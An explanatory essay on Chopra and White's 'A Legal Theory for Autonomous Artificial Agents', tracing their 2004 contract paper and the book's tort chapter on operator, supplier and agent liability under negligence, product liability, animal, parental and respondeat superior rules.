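# Samir Chopra and Laurence F. White on tort liability for harms caused by artificial agents

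## The book, its authors and their starting point, 2004 to 2011

Chopra and White's *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, published in 2011 by the University of Michigan Press, is a work of law and philosophy. It concerns computer programs and robots that act for a person or firm with some independence. Its examples include a spelling checker, a Wall Street trading system and a prototype robot assistant. Separate chapters cover the contracts such agents make, the knowledge they gather and whether they could be legal persons. The fourth chapter, "Tort Liability for Artificial Agents", deals with harm. When an artificial agent injures someone, liability could fall on the operator (the person or firm the agent works for), the supplier (whoever designs, develops, makes or sells it) or, more speculatively, the agent itself.

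After degrees in mathematical statistics and computer science, Samir Chopra wrote programs for voice and data switches at AT&T's Bell Labs. Chopra found the routine "a bit dispiriting", according to a 2012 interview in Clarion, *Rethinking the Machine*, and left to take a doctorate in philosophy at the City University of New York. Chopra's curriculum vitae lists a computer science post at Brooklyn College from 2002 and a transfer to the philosophy department in January 2010. Laurence F. White is a financial regulation lawyer. When the two published their first joint paper in 2004, White worked at the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator. They stated in a footnote that the paper did not represent the authority's position. By 2019, according to the World Government Summit, White was supporting the Financial Stability Board, an international body, in its work on financial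 technology, including AI.

### Four kinds of liability

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can claim compensation. Most of the arguments about artificial agents concern four ways a defendant can come to owe that compensation.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused them damage of a kind the law compensates. A driver who reads a text message, runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg is liable in negligence. If the driver had been attentive and the light green, the cyclist would have no negligence claim, however bad the injury.

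Under strict liability, a claimant must prove causation and damage but not carelessness. A demolition firm whose dynamite cracks a neighbour's wall may have to pay even if it took every sensible precaution. Lawyers disagree about why that is fair. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, defends it on moral grounds, arguing that people who hand a task to something that cannot care about others, whether dynamite or AI, can wrong those it injures even while behaving reasonably.

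Product liability is the liability of makers and sellers for harm caused by defective products. If a new kettle has a faulty switch and sets fire to a kitchen, the householder can claim against the manufacturer. The parties usually argue about whether the product was defective in its manufacture, its design or the warnings that came with it.

Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong committed by someone else, because of one's relationship to that person. The main example is *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), the rule that an employer is liable for torts employees commit within the scope of their employment. If a bakery's van driver carelessly knocks down a pedestrian while making deliveries, the bakery is liable even if it did nothing wrong. The rule does require that the driver committed a wrong, which makes it hard to apply to a program in the driver's place, because a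 program owes nobody a duty under current law.

### The 2004 paper

Chopra and White began with a puzzle about contracts rather than injuries in *Artificial Agents*, their 2004 paper for the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. A contract needs two parties who agree on terms and intend to be bound. Suppose a shop's website sells a camera at three in the morning. The program is not a legal person (an entity that can hold legal rights and duties, and typically sue, be sued and own property), so the only possible parties are the shop and the customer. Yet nobody at the shop knows about the sale, and it is hard to say in what sense the shop agreed to it.

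The paper compares five solutions. They give much the same result when the program works properly but different results when it goes wrong, for example if it sells a £900 camera for £9.

Most approaches of the time, including most proposed legislation, treated the program as a tool of its operator. The program's actions then count as the operator's own, "whether or not they are intended, predicted, or mistaken", so the shop has to honour the £9 sale. Chopra and White point out that this is stricter than the rule for human agents, because a shop can get out of a bargain that a human clerk had no authority to make. The shop bears the loss at first, but in many cases it could recover the money from the program's designer, either under their contract or through product liability. A court could also soften the rule by reading in a requirement of reasonableness. Without that requirement, they thought,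 it would seem unjust and economically inefficient to make operators bear the losses from erratic behaviour. The problem was not yet obvious in 2004 only because the programs then in use had so little autonomy.

Two other solutions stay within ordinary contract law. On the unilateral-offer view, the shop makes a standing offer to the whole world, as the owner of a vending machine does, and the customer accepts by using the site. On the objective theory of intention, which dominates in the United States, the shop is bound by what the other side could reasonably take it to have agreed to, whatever anyone at the shop actually had in mind. On both views, a customer who should have realised that no shop would sell the camera for £9 cannot hold the shop to that price, and so bears the loss of the bargain.

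The fourth solution makes the program a legal agent without making it a legal person. A legal agent acts for another, the principal, and its acts have legal effects for the principal as far as its authority extends. That authority may be actual (the principal gave it) or apparent (the principal let outsiders believe in it). Chopra and White take a program's authority to be the range of contracts it has the instructions and the means to conclude. They call this the "agent as slave" solution because their precedent is the Roman slave, who was not a legal person but could still bind a master by contract. If the £9 sale lies outside the program's actual and apparent authority, the shop can disclaim it. The customer cannot sue the program, because it is not a legal person, but may have a product liability claim against the designer.

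If the program were a legal person, the shop would still escape liability, but the customer could sue the program for acting without authority, and the program might conceivably sue its designer in turn. Chopra and White saw little to gain from this in the contract setting, because the other solutions were adequate and customers seldom rely on the right to sue an agent who lacked authority. It is also unclear whether many communicating copies of the same software would count as one entity or several. A court judgment against a program is useful only if the program has assets, and Chopra and White could suggest only that it might earn some by working for its users or operators.

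The customer's fallback claim against the designer is weaker than it may look, because a lost bargain is a purely financial loss. Cofone (2018) notes in *Servers and Waiters* that American tort law treats economic and physical harm differently. American courts have limited claims over data lost when a computer froze, even when the data were plainly valuable. A person run over by a delivery robot does not face that limit.

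### Autonomy and unpredictability

The word "erratic" is important to the paper's argument. Chopra and White introduced it in reply to the legal scholar Ian Kerr, who had argued that the objective theory fails once a device acts autonomously, by which he meant in a way "unknown or unpredicted" by the party using it. Chopra and White argue that an autonomous act is, almost by definition, unknown to the principal at the time, but need not be unpredictable. A good employee makes decisions all day that the employer never hears about, yet keeps within known limits and behaves much as the employer would expect.

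On this view, the website that sells cameras all night at sensible prices is autonomous, and its sales bind the shop without legal difficulty. The £9 sale is different because no reasonable customer would conclude that the shop had assented to it. So erratic conduct, rather than autonomy, limits the unilateral-offer and objective theories. The distinction is useful but harder to apply in practice. A program that learns from its surroundings may stay within its limits for years and then leave them, and the paper gives no test for how surprising its behaviour must be to count as erratic.

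Chopra and White write that the choice among the five solutions depends on whether the risk of erratic behaviour should fall on operators or on the people who deal with their agents. They recognise this as a question of efficient risk allocation in the economics of law, which they put outside the paper's scope. They forecast that the tool view would survive for some time "on grounds of convenience and justice", and that the slave analysis and then personhood might follow as agents grew more sophisticated.

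The 2004 paper does not offer a theory of torts. It mentions product liability only as a way for someone to recover money after a contract has gone wrong, and its results do not carry over to injuries. A customer chooses to deal with a website and can ask whether a price is believable, but a pedestrian has not chosen to deal with a passing robot. Authority also works differently in tort. Under *respondeat superior*, a bakery is liable for its driver's carelessness even though the bakery never authorised it. Chopra and White's statement that an operator could disclaim acts outside its agent's authority is about contracts.

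### From contracts to a general theory

Over the next seven years Chopra and White extended the idea of the artificial agent as a legal agent to other fields. The curriculum vitae lists further joint papers on attributing a program's knowledge to its principal (2005), on Google's scanning of email (2007) and on contracts (2009), the last of which became the book's second chapter. It lists no joint paper on torts. Chopra's *Rights For Autonomous Artificial Agents?* (2010) comes closest, with a sentence that proposes applying the established rules of liability between principals and agents to programs but does not explain how. The tort chapter therefore had much less earlier work to build on than the chapters around it.

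The book takes up the economic question that the 2004 paper set aside, again for contracts. In *Artificial Agents and the Law*, a blog post written just before an online symposium on the book, Chopra (2012) says that the book's second chapter compares how the rival treatments allocate risk and finds that legal agency does better. He also gives two reasons for changing the law: a change can bring better outcomes, and existing categories are strained when lawyers have to put an autonomous robot in the same category as a hammer.

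Chopra and White intend the changes to be small. The book's introduction, which Chopra reproduced in *Concurring Opinions Online Symposium on A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, sets out to "apply and extend" existing theories of agency, knowledge, liability and personhood, and stresses "legal continuity". Judges in common-law countries usually proceed this way, looking for the settled case that something new most resembles. Cofone explains that they can agree on the resemblance without first agreeing on a complete theory. The choice of comparison can decide the result. Chopra gave *Clarion* the example of a robotic vehicle, which a court might liken to an animal, a child or a bulldozer parked overnight by the roadside. Each comparison brings a different duty of care and amount of liability for the humans involved.

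In the book, Chopra and White argue that artificial agents could in principle meet the conditions for legal personality, but they first recommend legal agency without personhood. They think personhood can wait until such agents have a much larger place in social and economic life. Readers who know the book only by reputation may expect them to call for personhood now, and the publisher's description presents them as "arguing for the legal personhood of an artificial agent". Chopra (2012) complained of this impression in a second post titled *Artificial Agents and the Law*.

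The book's other main tool is the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's method of explaining a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. Someone playing against a chess program takes this stance by thinking that the program wants to save its queen and has noticed the threat from the bishop. The player can then predict the next move without knowing the code or having a view on whether the program is conscious. In 2004 Chopra and White used the stance to answer the objection that programs cannot exchange promises. They argued that if a seller's program emails the buyer the correct details and updates the database properly, that is enough to credit it with the intention a contract requires, and they did not see how else a court could decide the matter. The book opens its first chapter with the same idea. In *Report on Concurring Opinions Symposium on Artificial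 Agents*, Chopra (2012) says that he and White meant it both as a working method and as a way of examining what intentionality is in general.

It is less clear how much the stance helps with torts. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, distinguish the role of intent in assent to a bargain from its roles in assigning blame and judging foreseeable risk. A negligence claimant does not have to show that anyone intended harm, so a court can decide many injury cases by considering what the operator or supplier should have foreseen, without ascribing beliefs to the machine. The stance is more useful when someone proposes to judge the machine's own conduct as they would an employee's.

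The 2004 paper and the book use "user" differently, which could mislead anyone who reads them together. The paper calls the party on whose behalf the agent works the "operator". It avoids "user" in that sense because readers might confuse it with the shopper on the other side of the deal, which is what "user" generally means where it does appear. The book's introduction groups "users or operators" as people who make contracts or cause harm through agents, and distinguishes them from the people whom agents might harm.

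The tort chapter opens with "Navigating Analogies" (4.1), then discusses liability for artificial agents understood as "instrumentalities", or tools (4.2), and as "actors and agents" (4.3). It then covers the liability of suppliers (4.4) and of the artificial agent itself (4.5), and ends with a conclusion (4.6). This outline comes from the publisher's table of contents, and the account of the chapter's arguments below relies on later scholars who cite its pages.

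## The artificial agent as a tool or product: operators and suppliers in the 2011 chapter

Section 4.2 of the chapter treats the artificial agent as an "instrumentality", a thing somebody uses, and section 4.4 covers its suppliers. On this view, a delivery robot that breaks a pedestrian's leg has no more duties of its own than a van or a ladder, so the pedestrian needs a claim against the shop that ran it or the firm that built it. The rules for both claims come from general tort law. Most of the commentary applying them to artificial agents was written after Chopra and White's book and does not necessarily reflect the book's conclusions.

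American litigants were already treating machines this way when the book came out. Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, reports that nobody suing over surgical robots had claimed that the robot itself was liable. Vladeck thought this made sense for the machines of the time, because their decisions could be traced to human design and programming, and humans kept control or could take it back. Anyone who had helped shape those decisions was potentially responsible under existing rules, which needed no revision. Vladeck had doubts about later machines that act on information they gather themselves, in situations their makers did not anticipate.

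### The operator's own conduct

Treating the agent as a tool is hard on operators in contract but fairly lenient when the agent causes an accident. In contract, it obliged the shop to honour the £9 camera sale. In tort, if a shopkeeper deliberately steers a robot into a rival, the blow is the shopkeeper's own act, just as it would be with a stick. But if the robot swerves by itself and injures a pedestrian, the shop was only using a tool that went wrong, and a pedestrian who sues in negligence has to show that the shop used it carelessly.

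The shop might be careless in choosing the machine, for example by sending a robot built for warehouse floors along a crowded pavement. It might configure the robot carelessly, by setting the speed limit too high or using a map that leaves out a flight of steps. Or it might keep the robot running despite a week of reports of near misses.

It is harder to say how closely an operator must watch a working machine. Vladeck cites American decisions from 1991 and 2006 that require pilots to stay vigilant while the autopilot is on, watching for other traffic and checking that the system is working. That duty makes sense when the human can notice a problem and deal with it. Designers of driverless cars may have good reason to discourage drivers from intervening, because a driver may have missed a siren or a car in the blind spot and will react more slowly than the system. Vladeck's example of a bad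 intervention is Air France flight 447, whose pilots made the situation worse when they took over after ice disabled the autopilot's sensors.

A court therefore cannot assume that more human intervention means more care. An employee who watches forty robots on one screen may have had no real chance to prevent an accident, but is easy to blame. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the researcher Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" to a human reviewer in this position when the records don't show what the reviewer could see.

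The pedestrian's own carelessness also affects damages. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), most American courts either reduce damages by the claimant's share of the fault or refuse any payment to a claimant who was more at fault than the defendant. Suppose the damages are $100,000 and the pedestrian, who was looking at a phone, was 60% to blame. The pedestrian would receive $40,000 under the first rule and nothing under the second.

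### Harm that nobody predicted

Foreseeability matters at two points in a negligence claim. A court considers it when deciding whether the operator took reasonable care, since people only have to guard against dangers that a reasonable person would have expected. The court considers it again under proximate cause, which requires the injury to be a foreseeable result of the carelessness. The claimant must also prove causation in fact, which usually means showing that the injury would not have happened if the operator had been careful.

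A shop's robot might learn from experience that people step aside when it speeds up, begin to accelerate towards pedestrians, and hit one who does not move. If nobody had seen such behaviour before, the shop may have had no reason to guard against it. Even if the shop had carelessly skipped a software update, the pedestrian would still have to show that the update would have prevented the collision. That may be impossible if nobody can explain why the robot behaved as it did. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues that the reasoning of systems that teach themselves is hidden from both users and creators, so it is difficult to connect the injury to any particular person's conduct.

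Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how generally a court describes it. Hardly anyone would have foreseen a robot that learned to bully pedestrians, but anyone could foresee that a moving robot might run into somebody. *Acting with AI* (2026) discusses a later argument by Lior that courts should use the more general description, because failures of AI systems are foreseeable as a class even when the particular failure is not. It accepts that this description helps establish a duty of care, but objects that it does not help a court divide the fault among several parties. Even if everyone agrees that a collision was foreseeable, the pedestrian still has to identify something the shop should have done differently.

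An operator's ignorance of what the agent is doing at a given moment is much less of an obstacle. Chopra and White argued in 2004 that a contracting agent's act can be predictable even if the principal doesn't know about it, and the same is true of accidents. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) observes that an AI agent may make hundreds of decisions after one instruction, and that its user could not foresee many of them but may be able to foresee the steps the task requires. It also expects negligence to become more useful as the dangers of AI agents become better known. That would help later victims, but the first person hurt by a new kind of failure has the weakest claim.

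Some defendants may try to use the machine's autonomy as a defence. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that if liability depended mainly on culpability, the people who design and operate AI agents could cite the agents' autonomy to absolve themselves. In general tort law, another person's free and deliberate act can break the chain of causation between the defendant and the injury. An operator who regards the robot as a tool cannot easily argue that it acted freely and deliberately. The operator can still argue that the malfunction was unforeseeable, which may defeat the claim.

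### Strict liability for dangerous activities

A claimant who cannot prove carelessness may turn to strict liability, which American law imposes for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under the American Law Institute's influential restatement of tort law, such an activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

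Few of the artificial agents of 2011 would have met both conditions. A small, slow delivery robot is not very dangerous if its operator is careful, and a trading program does not physically injure anyone. The second condition also becomes harder to meet as a technology spreads. Driving kills many people but is too common to fall under the rule. English law has its own strict liability rule, from the 1868 case *Rylands v Fletcher*, for dangerous things that escape from someone's land. It would not help the pedestrian, because the House of Lords confirmed in 2003 that it does not cover personal injury.

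In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, Henson (2024) argues that AI does belong among the abnormally dangerous activities because its creators admit they do not know what it is capable of, for good or ill. This argument is more persuasive for a powerful experimental system than for a spelling checker. But the restatement requires knowing that the risk is highly significant, which is different from not knowing how large it is.

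Keepers of wild animals are also strictly liable, under a separate rule. Chopra and White state this rule on page 130 of the book, in a passage Lior quotes, and it is relevant to the comparison between artificial agents and animals.

### Supplier negligence and the three product defects

The pedestrian can sue the robot's manufacturer in negligence despite having no contract with it. Since *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), British courts have required people to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable injury to anyone closely affected by what they do, and American law had already reached a similar position for manufacturers. The pedestrian has to find carelessness in the robot's development, such as the engineers' failure to test its brakes on wet ground, but outsiders seldom see such lapses. Tschider, writing in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*, argues that the current rules, together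 with contracts that limit liability, distance AI developers from the harm and obscure where a problem began.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cites a 2014 article that called software "unusual" because vendors could disclaim all liability and had no duty of care. A disclaimer in a software licence binds the shop that accepted it, but not a passing pedestrian. It may, however, stop a shop that has paid the pedestrian from recovering the money from the supplier.

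Product liability appears to offer the pedestrian an easier claim, though it covers only injuries from a product's foreseeable uses, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) notes. The claimant must also prove one of the three kinds of defect defined in the 1998 restatement of product liability law.

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. One robot in a batch of ten thousand might leave the factory with a loose brake cable. Liability is truly strict only for this kind of defect, which suits software badly because copies of a program are normally identical. Lior adds that if an AI system performed according to its code, a claimant usually cannot trace the damage to a specific manufacturing problem. A programming error could still count as a manufacturing defect if the code does not do what its designers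 specified. Blackman (2012), in *Regulation of Liability For Risks of Physical Injury From "Sophisticated Robots"*, records this distinction in notes on a conference session where Chopra discussed a paper by the legal scholar F. Patrick Hubbard. Faults in design get a cost-benefit test, and faults in "coded implementation" get strict liability. It is unclear from the notes whether the distinction was Chopra's or Hubbard's. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, would also treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, so that claimants would not have to meet the harder test for design defects.

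That harder test applies when every robot in the batch has the same weakness. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Courts compare the costs and benefits of the alternative. Suppose a better sensor would add $50 to the cost of each of ten thousand robots and would prevent twenty injuries costing $60,000 each. The sensors would cost $500,000 and prevent $1.2 million of harm, so the pedestrian has a good case. If they would prevent only five of those injuries, or $300,000 of harm, the case is much weaker.

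An engineer can estimate these figures for a sensor. But the claimant has to show that a safer design was possible, and Lior thinks this would be extremely difficult for a system that nobody can fully explain. In the surgical robot cases that Vladeck cites, decided between 2009 and 2011, the courts granted the manufacturers summary judgment, which ends a case before trial when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide.

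The third kind of defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about foreseeable risks. Lior points out that the duty covers risks reasonably known at the time of sale, and that a supplier can easily meet it by attaching a long list of warnings. Users may also modify a robot in ways its maker did not expect. A warning does little to help a pedestrian directly, since the pedestrian never sees the manual, but it may help indirectly because a shop that ignores it has probably been negligent.

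The design and warning tests both refer to foreseeable risks, so a claimant who could not prove foreseeability in negligence may have the same problem here. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how "strict" product liability has drifted towards negligence in these two categories. It presents a return to liability without fault, the standard for manufacturing defects, as a viable option for AI.

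### Product or service, and purely financial loss

These product rules apply only if the artificial agent is a product. A person harmed by a poor service generally has to prove negligence, so in 2011 the available claim could depend on whether software was classified as a product or a service. The 1998 restatement defined a product mainly as tangible personal property and left open whether software was one. European law in 2011 defined products as movable goods and electricity, without mentioning software. In *Winter v G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), an American appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who became ill after relying on a book about mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be.

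A robot was easy to classify as a product because its software came inside a physical machine. A program that a hospital used over the internet to recommend drug doses was much closer to a service, and custom-written software fell in between. The classification could affect the size of a settlement. Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, reports an estimate that American settlements in product design cases were typically almost ten times as high as in human negligence cases.

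A claimant who has lost only money faces a further obstacle, however the court classifies the software. Cofone cites *Aikens v Debow* (2000), in which a motel owner lost business after a truck damaged a bridge. West Virginia's highest court held that someone who suffers no injury or property damage, and has no contract with the defendant, must show a special relationship with the defendant to recover in negligence. US product liability law also generally excludes purely financial loss. So if a bank's faulty trading program makes prices fall and ruins an outside investor, the investor will probably recover nothing, even if the bank was careless.

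The line depends on the type of loss rather than on whether the agent has a body. Cofone notes that a program with no body can hurt someone by changing the temperature in a house or unlocking a gate. Cofone adds that most civil law countries, such as those of continental Europe, do not treat financial and physical harm differently in this way.

Even a physically injured claimant with a plausible case may not know whom to sue. A robot's sensors, control software and maps may come from different suppliers, each of whom can blame the others. Blackman's notes from 2012 record this difficulty and a harder case, in which several robots coordinate and their combined behaviour causes the injury. One response in the notes is for claimants to ask legislatures to ease the burden of proof.

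## The artificial agent as an actor: animals, children and employees in the 2011 chapter

Lior reports that, on page 119, Chopra and White describe the main difficulty in applying liability rules to artificial agents as working out which case law to use. On page 120 they compare artificial agents with animals, children, prisoners or slaves, and extremely hazardous activities.

Apart from hazardous activities, these comparisons are with living beings that act for themselves while someone else pays for the damage. Using them changes what a victim has to prove. If a delivery robot is treated like a dog, a child or an employee rather than a tool, an injured pedestrian's case may depend on what the shop knew about the robot, how well the shop controlled it, or how the robot itself behaved.

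### Animals

The law has separate liability rules for different kinds of animals. Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, lists separate sections of the American restatement for straying livestock, wild animals and abnormally dangerous animals. Chopra and White state the rules for wild and domestic animals on page 130.

The keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for harm that results from a danger typical of its class. The victim doesn't have to show that the keeper was careless or that the animal had hurt anyone before. If a tiger escapes from a well-built cage and mauls a visitor, the keeper is liable.

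The owner of a domestic animal is strictly liable only if the owner knew, or had reason to believe, that it had a dangerous tendency unusual for its kind. Lawyers sometimes say that every dog gets "one free bite", because until a dog shows that it is dangerous, its owner usually has no reason to know. Once the owner knows, precautions are no defence, so the owner of a dog known to bite is liable even if a sound muzzle unexpectedly snaps.

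The restatement defines a wild animal as one from a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained. A small delivery robot hardly fits this definition, though an armed one might. The pedestrian would therefore probably have to rely on the rule for domestic animals and prove what the shop knew about the danger. Near-miss reports would be good evidence of that knowledge.

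A widespread fault has opposite effects under the two rules. If every robot of one model tends to turn corners too tightly and clip people's ankles, the danger is typical of the class, as the wild animal rule requires. Under the domestic animal rule, the same fact helps the shop, because the tendency is not unusual for robots of that kind. A court would have to decide whether to compare the robot with others of the same model or with delivery robots in general.

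Software also complicates the question of what the owner knew. One dog's bite is weak evidence about another dog, but if a robot in Leeds runs someone over, an identical robot in Bristol probably has the same tendency. The supplier may learn of the Leeds accident long before the shop that owns the Bristol robot does, and the rule depends on the owner's knowledge. An update might then fix the fault but introduce a new one that nobody has seen. If owners get a "free bite" for each new tendency, a series of victims could go without compensation.

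### Children, prisoners and slaves

Chopra and White note that people generally have no duty to stop others from causing harm (page 132). Parents are an exception. Under the restatement's rule, given on page 133, they must take reasonable care to control their young children so that the children do not deliberately hurt others or create an unreasonable risk of injury. The duty applies only if the child had a tendency to cause that type of damage and the parents knew of it (pages 133–134).

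Suppose a ten-year-old has twice thrown stones at cars from a bridge. If the parents know this and let the child play there alone, the next driver whose car is hit has a good claim against them. If they forbid the bridge and keep a close watch, but the child slips out one evening anyway, the driver probably has no claim. The main difference from the dog is that an owner who knows it is dangerous is liable whatever precautions they took, while parents are liable only if they failed to take reasonable ones. The child comparison therefore gives victims less protection than either animal rule. This is true of the common law but not of every legal system, since French courts have held parents strictly liable since 1997.

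The parental rule, applied to a robot, is close to ordinary negligence by the operator, but it also requires a known tendency. Reasonable care may require more of a shop than of a parent, because a shop can switch its robot off or confine it to a mapped route, and a parent cannot do this with a child. The supplier can retrain the robot or change its code, which the shop cannot do, so a court that took the comparison seriously might find that both the shop and the supplier had a duty to control the robot.

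Custodians of prisoners are in a similar position. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), young offenders on a working trip escaped at night while their supervising officers slept, took a yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the damaged yacht's owner a duty of care. The owner still had to prove that the officers had been careless.

Under Roman law, a master whose slave wrongfully injured someone could either pay the damages or hand the slave over to the victim, so the master never had to lose more than the slave was worth. Under a modern version of this rule, a shop whose $5,000 robot caused a pedestrian $100,000 of harm could hand over the robot and leave the pedestrian $95,000 short. The "agent as slave" solution in Chopra and White's 2004 paper was about contracts, so it does not imply that they favoured such a limit for injuries.

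### *Respondeat superior*

Chopra and White discuss *respondeat superior* on page 128. The rule would make the operator liable even if it had not been careless itself, unlike the similar claims of negligent hiring and negligent supervision. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* classes those two claims as primary liability, because the employer is held responsible for its own failure to choose or oversee the worker properly. Vicarious liability is secondary, because the employer is held responsible for what the worker did.

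Lawyers usually justify making employers pay for their workers' mistakes by saying that the employer profits from the work, can insure against accidents, and will choose and train workers more carefully if it is liable. Employees are also often too poor to compensate the people they injure. These reasons apply at least as well to a robot, which has no money.

To hold an employer vicariously liable, the victim must prove that the worker committed a tort, that the worker was the defendant's employee, and that the tort happened in the course of employment. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman 2021) draws these elements from the common-law cases. Each element is hard to apply when the worker is a program. The difficulties below come from general tort and agency law, except where Chopra and White are named.

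An employer's liability depends on the employee's. In *Convit v. Wilson* (2009), the District of Columbia's highest court limited the employer's liability to that of the employee, "the only active tortfeasor". If a bakery's driver is careful and a pedestrian runs out in front of the van, the bakery owes nothing.

Because a robot has no legal duties to breach, the rule read literally would let the bakery escape vicarious liability by replacing its drivers with machines. A court could avoid this by judging the robot's behaviour as it would a person's, asking whether a reasonable driver would have gone that fast past a school. Dennett's intentional stance helps describe what the robot did, for example that it took a side street to save time, but the stance does not give the robot a legal duty. The court would still have to decide that a human standard of care applies to a machine.

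American law offers a partial precedent. In *Schubert v. August Schubert Wagon Co.* (1928), a man driving for his employer carelessly injured his wife. The law of the time barred her from suing him, but New York's highest court allowed her claim against the employer. So an employer can be liable for the act of someone the victim cannot sue. But the husband had still committed a legal wrong, and it is harder to say that a robot has.

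Courts distinguish employees from independent contractors, who are usually responsible for their own accidents. In a 2001 decision that Huberman cites, the Supreme Court of Canada considered how much control the employer had, whether workers supplied their own equipment or hired their own helpers, and whether they took financial risks or stood to profit. A delivery robot owns no equipment, hires nobody and earns nothing, so it isn't running its own business. Its lack of wages doesn't rule out employment either, since American law can treat an unpaid worker as an employee for this purpose.

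Control is harder to compare. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that the test concerns control over the manner of the work, and that the comparison with an employee fits less well when an agent decides whether, when and in what order to act. But hospitals employ surgeons and airlines employ pilots without directing their every movement. The right to give instructions is what matters, and a shop has that right if it can set the robot's route, limit its speed and recall it, even if it leaves most decisions to the robot.

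Consent is a bigger problem, because legal agency normally requires both sides to agree to the relationship, and a program cannot agree to anything in the usual sense. The commentary to the 2006 American restatement of agency law denies that a computer program can be an agent at all. It classes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when they malfunction in ways nobody anticipated.

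Chopra and White disagree with the restatement, and *Governing AI Agents* cites page 23 of their book as a challenge to it. The paper also cites page 24 for the suggestion that artificial agents could be "constructive agents". Lawyers use "constructive" when the law treats something as present although a usual element is missing. For example, a person who could easily have discovered a fact may have constructive knowledge of it. Similarly, the law would treat a constructive agent as an agent even though it had not agreed to the role.

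That would answer the objection about consent, but it would not be enough to establish *respondeat superior*. An independent contractor can also be someone's agent, and the principal is not usually liable for the contractor's road accidents. The victim would still have to show that the robot resembled an employee rather than an independent contractor.

An artificial agent may also have two possible employers. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, and the driver carelessly injured someone. The House of Lords held the authority liable because it still controlled how the driver worked the crane, although the stevedores told him what to lift. If a shop tells a rented robot where to deliver but the supplier controls how it drives, the supplier could be the employer under that precedent.

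The restatement of agency law treats an employee's act as outside the scope of employment if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Courts have long distinguished a "detour", such as taking a longer road to avoid traffic, from a "frolic", such as taking the employer's van to the seaside for the afternoon. The employer is liable for an accident during a detour but generally not for one during a frolic.

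*Acting with AI* applies this distinction to what it terms "autonomous drift", in which an AI system causes harm by a path that its user did not fully choose and its developer did not specifically foresee. If a robot leaves its route because it has learned that an alley is quicker, it is still delivering the groceries. It has no personal purposes to pursue, and Lior later argued that nothing an AI agent does could fall outside the scope of its work. A harder case would be a faulty robot that abandons its delivery and circles a car park for an hour, which serves no purpose for the shop or anyone else.

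Some courts would connect even that behaviour to the business. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunk Coast Guard seaman returning to a ship in drydock turned some wheels on the dock wall for no apparent reason. The ship fell against the dock and damaged it. The seaman was not trying to serve the Coast Guard, but the court held the government liable because such accidents were a characteristic risk of keeping a crew there. The court would have decided differently if he had damaged property in the street on the way back.

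The court did not require the government to have foreseen that particular act, although a negligence claim would have required this. This is the main advantage of applying *respondeat superior* to machines that behave unpredictably. A shop might have had no reason to expect its robot to circle the car park, but it chose to send the robot out, and moving robots do sometimes run into people.

### Liability of the agent itself

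Section 4.5 of the chapter concerns the responsibility and liability of the artificial agent. A pedestrian injured by a careless van driver can sue both the driver and the driver's employer. The pedestrian could sue a robot in the same way only if the law recognised it as a person, it could break a duty of care, and it had assets to pay damages. According to Kurki's *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019), an AI can be held liable in tort only if it can own property.

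An agent can be a person without managing its own affairs. In 2004, Chopra and White pointed out that corporations, children and people who lack mental capacity may need others to act for them. In the book, they distinguish dependent from independent legal personality and predict that artificial agents will receive only the dependent kind unless they become highly autonomous (p. 159). They describe the grant of personality as "a matter of decision rather than discovery" (p. 154), to be settled on practical grounds. In 2012, Chopra called this the speculative part of the book.

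The money for damages could come from a fund that the operator or supplier sets up in the robot's name, or from insurance that covers the robot's liability. If the fund held $20,000 and the pedestrian's injuries cost $100,000, someone else would have to pay the remaining $80,000. It therefore matters a great deal whether the robot's liability is added to the operator's or replaces it. A shop that could transfer all its liability to a robot with a small fund would be protected in the way that shareholders in a limited company are, at the pedestrian's expense.

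If the robot were liable in addition to the shop, personhood might strengthen a claim against the shop. A robot with legal duties could commit a tort, and the shop could then be liable under *respondeat superior*, much as it would be for a human driver's tort.

### Weighing the rules

These rules differ mainly in who bears the cost of behaviour that nobody could have predicted. The victim bears it under negligence and the parental rule. The owner of a domestic animal is liable only if the animal repeats the behaviour. Under *respondeat superior*, the operator is liable from the first incident if a court accepts the comparison with an employee. The wild animal rule also covers a first accident, but only for dangers typical of the class.

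Lior counts Chopra and White among the advocates of the agency approach, and their general preference for legal agency without personhood supports this. Chopra, in *The Law of Artificial Agents*, describes the book's aim as a theory of legal agency "with or without legal personality" that protects human interests. But the pages Lior cites for this classification concern personality (154) and the difficulty of choosing the case law (119), and do not establish that Chopra and White thought *respondeat superior* better than the other rules for every accident. Their finding that agency allocates risk better than the alternatives was about contracts.

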